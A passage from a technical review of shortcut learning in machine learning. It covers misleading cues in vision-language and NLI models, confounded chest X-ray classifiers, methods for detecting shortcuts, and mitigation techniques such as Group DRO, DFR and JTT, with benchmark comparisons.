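½e_O + ½e_N + d(e_C − e_N),

where e_C is its error rate on misleading questions, e_N its error rate on ordinary questions with the same correct answer, and e_O its error rate on ordinary questions with the opposite answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A gets 4% of ordinary questions and 60% of misleading ones wrong, while model B gets 10% and 20% wrong.

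| Share of misleading questions | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| 25% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 15.0% |

Model A is the better choice when misleading questions make up less than about 13% of the set, and model B is better above that share.

Real models show the same pattern. When pasted sentences denied visible objects, choosing the model with the fewest errors on ordinary questions led to an error rate 17 to 26 points above the best model's. Choosing by the models' own confidence could be more than 40 points worse, because misled models stayed confident, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.94 on clean images. On other test sets, Mohammad and Younis also ranked 18 models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The correlation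 between the rankings was −0.15, so the first was practically useless for predicting the second.

They measure how much each model relies on a cue. For scene context, they erase an object from a photograph, leave the objects that usually appear with it, and ask the model whether the erased object is there. From the error rate on these questions, they subtract the model's error rate when asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, so that a general tendency to say "yes" does not count as reliance. To predict a model's error rate, they multiply its reliance by the share of misleading questions and add its error rate on ordinary questions.

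On new images where 80% of the questions were misleading, choosing by this prediction lowered the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% in two image collections. It brought no clear gain in a third, COCO, where nearly every model already answered most of the misleading questions correctly. Estimating the share of misleading questions required 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from each collection. A model's reliance on scene context did little to predict its reliance on pasted text, so a model that resists one cue may still follow another. CueDial covers only whether objects are present, and its results may not extend to counting or to questions about attributes.

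### Training on questions that need the video

Removing training questions that can be answered from the text alone should encourage a model to use the visual input. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Video-R1-260K, a set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of them correctly without the visual input. Zhang and colleagues removed those questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training favours those with above-average rewards. The table shows average accuracy on three video benchmarks by the number of frames the model received from each video.

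| Training | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All questions | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Only questions that GPT-5-mini failed without visual input | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The model trained on the filtered data scored up to 6.2 points higher than Video-R1, which was trained on all the questions, but only 2.2 to 2.4 points higher than the base model. Much of its advantage over Video-R1 therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by training on everything. Video-R1's developers also prepared a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so the choice of questions may not be the only difference. Removing the questions that GPT-5-mini can answer without the video also removes some that are easy or that it guessed correctly, and harder questions might help for reasons unrelated to vision. Still, the filtered model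 beat the base model by 1.6 to 3.2 points on test questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video.

Singla and colleagues used similar training on Qwen3.5-4B, with questions written to depend on the image. On 200 questions from new sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on which version of the questions they used. They rewarded properly formatted answers as well as correct ones, so better formatting could explain part of the gain.

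Ahmed and colleagues trained models to recognise when the image does not support an answer. Each training question appeared with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, training reduced the share of blank or wrong images that led to an unsupported answer from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The models also declined some questions that came with the right image. The rate varied widely, from 3.5% to 25% in four runs with the same model.

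## How can one tell that a model relies on a shortcut?

To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need evidence that a cue predicts the label in the training data, that the model uses the cue, and that the cue fails under some realistic change. Most detection methods provide only part of this evidence. For example, a model that can answer a visual question without the image may still use the image when it has one.

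### Baselines without the core evidence

A partial-input baseline is a separate model that learns the task from inputs that lack the core evidence. If it does better than guessing, something in the remaining input predicts the label.

In natural language inference, researchers can test for shortcuts by leaving out the premise, because the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and about 53% of MNLI. Always choosing the most common label gives 34% and 35%, respectively. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the most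 common label on six. On one dataset, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%.

The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. The workers often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, which made them longer. The SNLI instructions included the example "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailment.

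Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that received both sentences. The models scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 69% to 73% on the others. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the hypothesis cues. However, a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the second group, so the three models must have used a good deal of other information.

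Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose examples that a simple model could solve with surface cues, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, the original premise placed her in a green field, and the new one placed her on an ox in the Sahara. RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when a neutral hypothesis became an entailed one. A classifier based on words and short phrases got 16% of the edited SNLI examples right.

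A strong partial-input baseline suggests that the data contain a shortcut, but the full model must be tested separately to see whether it uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this work to more tasks and found that some full models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data. A weak baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts either. For instance, a hypothesis-only model cannot detect lexical overlap, because that cue requires both sentences.

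### Conflict tests, edits and matched controls

A model may give wrong answers in a conflict test such as HANS because it follows the cue or because it cannot process the evidence. Adding cases with the same kind of evidence but no misleading cue helps distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can test for a shortcut by making a minimal edit, which changes one property of an example, and comparing the model's answers before and after. If the model doesn't rely on the cue, its prediction should stay the same when they remove the cue without changing the right answer, and it should change when they keep the cue but alter the evidence to support a different answer. The first test isn't enough alone, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass it.

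An edit may change more than the cue it targets. Replacing "never" with "rarely" removes a negation, but it also weakens the claim. If the prediction then changes, the model may have responded correctly to the new meaning.

Researchers can avoid this problem with matched controls, comparing unedited examples that share the easy cues but differ in evidence, as Pan and colleagues did with context and unsupported utterances. These controls rule out only the cues that were matched, so another cue, such as the word "because", could still cause a difference in scores.

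### Data from elsewhere

Testing a model on data from another source can expose an unsuspected shortcut, because a cue created by the way one source collects data is often absent from another. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case, an X-ray model that recognised hospitals. The researchers trained it on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a scan with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on new scans from these two sources and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

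The gap between the model's AUC of 0.931 on the familiar sources and 0.815 in Indiana mostly reflects an inflated score on the familiar sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each source, where this ranking cannot help, the model scored 0.805 and 0.733. It also did at least as well in Indiana as models trained on only one source, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

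A network separate from the pneumonia model identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. This shows that the source was easy to detect, but not that the pneumonia model used it as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied how well the source predicted pneumonia. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the two sources.

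| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between the last two columns nearly disappears when the source doesn't predict pneumonia, and widens as the source becomes more predictive. This is good evidence that the networks used the source. They may also have become worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana, but this is less certain because only 39 of the 3,807 scans there showed it and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

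Without such an experiment, a drop in performance on new data could have many causes. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, for example, and its scans counted as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A model can also do well on new data because the same shortcut works there. Zech and colleagues point out that chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung, often appear in scans labelled with that condition. A model that detects the tubes might do well in many hospitals but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

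The cause of failure is less clear in a July 2026 study of fake news. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual language model on Urdu articles, where the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. The model reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the same collection. In a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, it labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. Half of the articles in that collection were real, so its accuracy was 50.1%.

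Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. That would explain the result, but the collections also differ in topic, with more politics in the first and more cricket and film in the second. To test the role of length, Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and trained again, which lowered F1 only to 0.922. This doesn't show whether the model had relied on length, because length still predicts the label after the cut: many real articles are shorter than 50 words, while the long fake ones are all exactly 50. Haroon also did not test the retrained model on the second collection.

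A model trained on English fake and real articles of similar length (429 and 395 words) did no better, with 50.1% accuracy on a second English collection. Haroon attributes this to publishers' styles, since all the real articles came from Reuters. A drop to chance accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a model relied on length. A more direct test would be to shorten the articles in the second Urdu collection to about 35 words and see whether the original model starts classifying them as real.

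### Searching for unknown cues

The methods so far either require researchers to name a cue or show a failure without identifying the cue. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes a program that proposes cues and tests whether a particular classifier uses them.

First, GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. The program then removes duplicates and repairs or discards faulty code. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 172. The program tests whether each remaining pattern predicts a label in one part of the data, repeats the test on another part, and keeps the ten best.

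The remaining steps test the classifier. A screening step uses examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label differs from the one the pattern suggests. The pattern passes if the classifier wrongly predicts the suggested label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code that detects the pattern checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits lower the probability of the suggested label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

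All ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, and the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio is the odds of the suggested label with the pattern divided by the odds without it.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop in probability, BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | both |
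| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 points | both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 points | neither |

The last pattern has the strongest link to a label, yet it failed the edit test. This result is better called undecided, because the drop was about as large as the one for negation, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. *UNMASK* treats the result as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it.

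A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern. But when patterns occur in the same example, the program removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each one.

The edit test also cannot show whether a cue is a shortcut. In a classifier of toxic comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, about 66 points. But insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should respond to them. On film reviews, none of the 13 tested patterns passed the test. These were mostly words such as "terrible", and the edits had to keep the review's sentiment. The classifier therefore didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have used their meaning.

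The search can find only cues that a short piece of code can detect, such as length, word choice and overlap. It would miss a writing style or a topic that no simple rule captures.

### Looking inside the network

Other researchers look for the shortcut in individual neurons. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used skin-cancer images in which coloured patches appeared beside 47% of the benign growths and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron just before the final classification layer, they made a heatmap of the image regions that drive it. The neuron's spurious score is

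s_i = (1/N) Σ_j (area of B_ij inside M_j) / (area of B_ij),

where B_ij is the region that neuron i responds to most in image j, M_j is the region that the cue covers, and N is the number of images. A score of 1 means that the neuron responds only to the cue.

In a ResNet-18, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost only to the patch, but many switched between patch and skin from one image to the next. Switching off the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant growths with a patch by only three percentage points, from 37% to 40%. Le and colleagues also removed the connections that handled the patch throughout the network. Accuracy on malignant growths without a patch then fell from 57% to about 49%, so the same connections evidently carried some of the core evidence.

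The two kinds of feature were harder to separate in a vision transformer. Few of its neurons responded mainly to the patch, and some of its attention heads linked the growth with the patch. The transformer's average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the ResNet-18. Yet it correctly classified only 16% of the malignant growths with a patch, so a low score does not mean that a model relies less on the shortcut. Calculating the score also requires a mask of the cue's location, so the method cannot be used to find a cue that nobody has identified.

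Explanations for whole predictions can be misleading too. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, trained a model on questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In its training images, every red square was to the left of the circle, so the model could count the red squares and ignore the circle. It scored 100% on such images and 49% on images that broke the shortcut. The researchers then applied several explanation methods to this model and to one trained without the shortcut. Two of the methods separated the models far less clearly than the test on shortcut-breaking images did. MultiViz placed about 44% of its weight on the relevant objects for both models, and MultiSHAP placed more on them for the model with the shortcut (69%) than for the model trained without it (62%).

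### Three verdicts on one classifier

An invented example shows how valid tests for a shortcut can seem to disagree. A classifier uses the score n + 3e to decide whether a premise contradicts a hypothesis. The cue n is +1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and −1 otherwise. The evidence e is +1 if the premise contradicts the hypothesis and −1 otherwise. In the training data, n matches the label 90% of the time.

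| Test | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that receives only n | 90% accuracy | The model may rely on negation |
| Conflict test: negation, no contradiction | Score of 1 − 3 = −2, the right answer | The model doesn't rely on negation |
| Edit: negation removed from a real contradiction, meaning unchanged | Score falls from 4 to 2, probability from 98% to 88% | The model uses negation |

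The baseline describes the data, so it would give the same result for any classifier. The other two tests are also compatible, because the negation adds to the score but clear evidence outweighs it.

If the sentences are harder and the classifier extracts only a fifth of the evidence, e is +0.2 or −0.2. A negated hypothesis that the premise does not contradict then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the classifier wrongly calls it a contradiction. A real contradiction without a negation scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so it ranks below the non-contradiction. The conflict test did not reveal this reversal because its examples were too easy.

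### A procedure

1. Specify the change in conditions that matters, such as a new hospital or causes that lie further back. List the cues it could break, including length, position and source. An automated search can add others.
2. Train a simple model on those cues alone. If it comes close to the full model's accuracy, ordinary test scores reveal little about whether the full model uses the evidence.
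3. Collect cases with the cue but no evidence, and cases with evidence but no cue. About 100 of each give a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. Include subtle evidence as well as obvious evidence, and for a ranking model, compare candidates for the same query.
4. Edit the cue without changing the right answer, then edit the evidence without changing the cue. Have people check a sample of the edits. An effect like the one for "always" and "never" would need about 120 pairs for an 80% chance of detection at the 1% significance level.
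5. Test the model on data from another source, and check which labels it predicts as well as how often it is right. If it fails, list the differences between the sources and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each plausible cue.
6. If retraining is affordable, vary how well the suspected cue predicts the label and keep everything else the same. Use several random seeds.

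## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and at what cost?

The right remedy for a shortcut depends on how much a developer knows about it. Some methods need a label for the shortcut on each training example, and others need only a description of it. A third group needs neither but relies on an assumption about how networks learn, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Balancing the groups

A developer who has labels for the shortcut can balance the training data so that the cue stops predicting the answer. The simplest way is to discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Larger datasets lose a similar share. Based on the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), balancing would keep 3.4% of the photographs in CelebA and 4.4% of the sentence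 pairs in a version of MNLI grouped by label and negation.

Reweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies the loss on each one by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. If the weights average 1, a waterbird on land gets 21.4 and a landbird on land gets 0.34. Puli and colleagues point out that this may make no difference after long training, because a linear model that can fit all its training examples approaches the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights are. To have a lasting effect, reweighting needs early stopping or a penalty on large parameters. Discarding examples can change the solution, but the model then overfits more easily.

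Neither approach works without minority examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in the training set. Ordinary training reached 46.4% worst-group accuracy on this version, compared with 64.9% on the usual one. Reweighting could not have helped, because there were no minority examples to give more weight to.

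When the training data contains every combination of cue and label, balancing those combinations can be hard to beat. Balancing greatly reduced position bias in Yu and colleagues' retrievers. *MIMM-X* (2025) created links between a lung condition and the patient's sex and age in chest X-ray training data, then reversed those links in the test data. All the existing methods it compared, except rebalancing, scored near 50%.

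*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that several mitigation methods still beat ordinary training when a minority of the group labels were wrong. But random groups generally did harm, so the paper advises against mitigation when nobody knows whether the labelled attributes are related to the bias.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

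minimise over θ: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_(i in g) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of examples in group g and ℓ is the loss on one example. In practice, each group has a weight q_g. At every step, the algorithm multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η a small constant, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the network on the weighted loss. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays 1 above that of the others gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative weight every 100 steps.

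Group DRO relies on a group's training loss to indicate how well the network will do on new members of that group. This fails once the network has memorised its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed unusually strong regularisation or early stopping for this reason.

Group DRO also works less well when training labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped some of the training labels in Waterbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 52.2% with 30% flipped. The way groups are defined may explain part of the drop. If the noisy labels determine the groups, flipping 10% of them moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group of waterbirds on land,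 which has only 56 real members. Group DRO would then put extra weight on a group made up mostly of mislabeled landbirds.

Jo and colleagues' own method gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled minority images from a validation set (data held back for tuning). It still reached 85.3% with 30% of the labels flipped, but it needs a clean validation set with group labels.

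### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced, takes less compute. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. According to *Sebra* (2025), DFR assumes that ordinary training already captures the core features, even from biased data, so only their weights in the final decision need correcting.

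LaBonte and Muthukumar take the division of neurons they observed as support for this assumption, because retraining the last layer could give more weight to the neurons that respond to the core evidence. But when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, the network may not learn that evidence in time, which leaves nothing useful to reweight.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows both outcomes. In one experiment, a network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted cues, each right 95% of the time. It scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on its worst group. DFR raised the worst group to 43.6%. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with randomised cues gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3%, so the original network had evidently learned little about cats and dogs. In a second experiment, on bird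 photographs with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer gave 95.7% and retraining everything gave 98.2%. DFR is therefore more likely to work on a pretrained network than on one that has learned only from the biased data.

The first experiment also shows that as shortcuts are added, some groups soon have almost no training examples. With four independent cues, each misleading in 5% of the 8,000 training pictures, the expected number of pictures in which all four are misleading is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. Group DRO reached only 34.4% in that setting, even with group labels.

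### Can balancing remove every correlation?

Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argued in 2022 that developers cannot solve the shortcut problem in language data by balancing it, because models keep finding smaller correlations after the obvious ones are removed. In a dataset of four very short reviews, suppose "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the three words appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the sentiment, but combinations of words still do. A developer who then balanced pairs of words, then triples, would eventually remove the meaning along with the shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky also worried that full balance would discard common sense and knowledge of the world. They preferred richer context, models that can decline to answer, and less reliance on large-scale fine-tuning.

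This is a strong objection to balancing everything, but a weaker one to balancing a particular cue. Eisenstein's restaurant reviews point to a selective approach, in which knowledge of the subject determines which correlations are harmful. Alavi adds a mathematical reply. In a simplified linear model with independent cues, a cue that is right with probability p has strength s = log(p/(1 − p)). The model classifies every group correctly, as long as the core evidence in the example is intact, exactly when

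s_core > sum of s over the remaining shortcuts.

Suppose the core evidence is right 99% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time. In log-odds, the core evidence has a strength of 4.60 and the shortcuts total 6.53, so the model fails on some groups where the shortcuts contradict the core evidence. Removing only the strongest shortcut lowers the total to 3.58, which is below 4.60, so the developer can leave the other two in place. However, real cues are seldom independent, and their strengths are hard to measure.

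### Training beside a biased model

Sometimes developers can describe a shortcut but have no labels for it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed in 2019 to let a second model absorb it. They first train a limited model that receives only the easy cue, such as a hypothesis without its premise. They then freeze this model and add its log-probabilities to those of the main model during training:

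p = softmax(log p_main + log p_biased).

The softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. After training, the biased model is discarded and the main one is used alone.

The earlier calculation with 95 majority and 5 minority examples shows why this can work. A biased model that has learned the shortcut gives the majority examples a margin of 2.94 and the minority examples a margin of −2.94. When the main model starts training with a score of zero, the slope of the loss is 0.05 for each majority example and 0.95 for each minority one. The majority's total push on the main model's shortcut weight is 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the minority's push in the opposite direction is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, while all 100 examples push the core weight up, so the main model starts by learning the evidence rather than the shortcut.

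The biased model must capture the shortcut and little else. If it also learns some of the core evidence, training puts less pressure on the main model to learn that evidence. Adding the scores is strictly correct only if the cue and the evidence are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the main model learns how much to rely on the biased one for each example.

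### Editing the examples

Counterfactual examples change the shortcut but keep the label. A developer might paste the same bird onto a new background, or rewrite a sentence without its negation. Training on these examples breaks the link between cue and label even if the original data contain no exceptions.

Fixing one shortcut this way can increase the harm from another. Suppose the core evidence has a strength of 1.73, the background 2.94 and a watermark 2.20. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.47, and the answer is right. After training removes the influence of the background, the total is 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47, and the answer is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. Earlier researchers named this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game.

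On a version of Waterbirds with both background and watermark shortcuts, Alavi found that editing the backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Editing the watermarks lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, 85.8% with edited watermarks and 98.2% with both. A developer who checks one shortcut at a time could miss either the losses or the gains.

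The edits must also keep the label correct. Alavi deliberately included bad edits that pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the original label. When training covered only the background, making 5% of the edits bad cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the simplified model, the tolerable share of bad edits grows as the edits cover more shortcuts and shrinks when one label is rarer than the other.

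Producing good edits automatically is still difficult. Alavi used language and image models to propose and make edits based on a classifier's mistakes. On the Waterbirds and UrbanCars benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the background. For text, rewriting MNLI examples in 12 ways raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, a much smaller gain than McCoy and colleagues got from examples built on the HANS templates.

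### When nobody has identified the shortcut

Training data alone cannot show which cue will remain predictive when conditions change. Alavi cites a 2022 proof by Lin and colleagues that two causal models can produce the same data even though a different feature is stable in each. Every method for reducing reliance on unknown shortcuts therefore needs an assumption beyond the training data.

Just Train Twice (JTT) assumes that networks learn the shortcut first. It trains an ordinary model for a few passes, collects the set E of training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a new model on

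Σ_(i not in E) ℓ_i + λ Σ_(i in E) ℓ_i,

with λ well above 1. If the first model follows the shortcut, its mistakes are mostly minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory supports this assumption for a simple shortcut, but it also shows that timing matters. If the first model stops before the shortcut dominates, its mistakes have little to do with the minority groups. If it trains for too long, it may memorise the exceptions and make no mistakes at all.

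Learning from Failure (LfF) trains both models at once, as *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) describes. The biased model uses a loss that amplifies whatever it finds easy. The other model gives each example the weight

L_biased / (L_biased + L_other),

where the two terms are the models' losses on that example. An example that the biased model finds hard, with losses of 3 and 1, gets a weight of 0.75. An easy one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09.

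Both methods treat difficulty as a sign that an example belongs to a minority, so they can amplify mistakes in the data. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds would create about 480 wrong labels, twice the number of minority images. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested corrupted examples that an attacker plants to manipulate a model. The rules that such methods use to find minority examples often selected 98.2% to 100% of the planted examples, a higher share than they selected of the real minority.

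Margin control changes the loss instead of the weights on the examples. It assumes that the core evidence determines the label, so a model that uses only this evidence can give every example the same margin. To encourage equal margins, Puli and colleagues use losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. The simplest is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced in *Gradient Starvation*:

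log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²,

where m is the margin. With λ = 0.1, the loss on each example is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Another version, called σ-stitch, uses the ordinary loss up to a threshold u and replaces any larger margin m by 2u − m. If u is 1, a margin of 3 costs as much as a margin of −1.

Puli and colleagues compared these losses with ordinary training and JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. They tuned each method twice, first with group labels on the validation data and then without. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each tuning in that order, averaged over two runs.

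| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% → 57.5% | 70.8% → 69.1% | 60.1% → 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% → 53.3% | 71.7% → 71.7% | 69.9% → 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% → 70.3% | 80.5% → 78.7% | 69.9% → 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% → 76.7% | 75.9% → 74.5% | 67.8% → 66.0% |

Without group labels, JTT did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, so calling it a method for unknown shortcuts overstates what it can do. Performance fell less with margin control, and each pass through the data took no longer than in ordinary training, while JTT took two to six times as long. But equal margins make less sense when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in many of the emotion-cause pairs on which annotators disagreed.

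### Results on shared benchmarks

Alavi trained the main methods under the same conditions, using a pretrained ResNet-50, the same optimiser and three runs each. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs, and its shortcut is the location. The table gives results for two of its hard versions. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

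| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Alavi's method, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| Alavi's method, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

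DFR did best among the three older methods on four of the five benchmarks, and Group DRO did best on the other. JTT fell below ordinary training on both versions of Spawrious. Alavi's method did best overall on the first two benchmarks, where it could use the same operations that created the shortcuts. With generated edits, the more realistic case, it did worse than DFR on three benchmarks and worse than ordinary training on CelebA.

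Results for the same method vary widely between papers. JTT scores 49.8% on CelebA here but 81.5% in Jo and colleagues' comparison. Differences in tuning probably explain much of this, since *SAGE* (2026) lists 81.1% for JTT on CelebA when the validation data have group labels and 40.6% when they don't. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods on small, strongly biased datasets and found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation data contain few minority examples. Waterbirds is unusual because its standard validation set contains many more minority examples than its training set.

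Improving worst-group accuracy can also lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues list an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for ordinary training, compared with 92.7% and 90.6% for Group DRO. If a share t of new images comes from the worst group and the rest follow the training mix, accuracy is 97.3 − 34.7t for ordinary training and 92.7 − 2.1t for Group DRO, so Group DRO is more accurate when t exceeds 14%. This assumes that the averages reflect the training mix and that the methods share the same worst group. DFR loses much less average accuracy, with an average of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, so under the same assumptions it beats ordinary training once t exceeds about 1%. On CivilComments, though, DFR did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 58.0% compared with 58.6% after ordinary training.

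A model's worst-group score can rise without the model relying less on the shortcut. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness* rescales the scores for each class after training, which makes ordinary networks competitive with Group DRO. With two labels and one fixed factor per class, rescaling just moves the decision boundary. More waterbirds on land are then classified correctly, but the order of the images stays the same, so a landbird on water that outranked a waterbird on land still does. Anyone who uses the scores to rank candidates should therefore check for ranking reversals directly.

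### Consistency training in language models

Language models often change their answers because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without the hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four versions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026).

| Version | What training matches with and without the hint |
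|---|---|
| BCT | The text of the answer |
| ACT | The network's internal activations |
| AttCT | The attention patterns |
| RMCT | How often sampled answers give the hinted letter |

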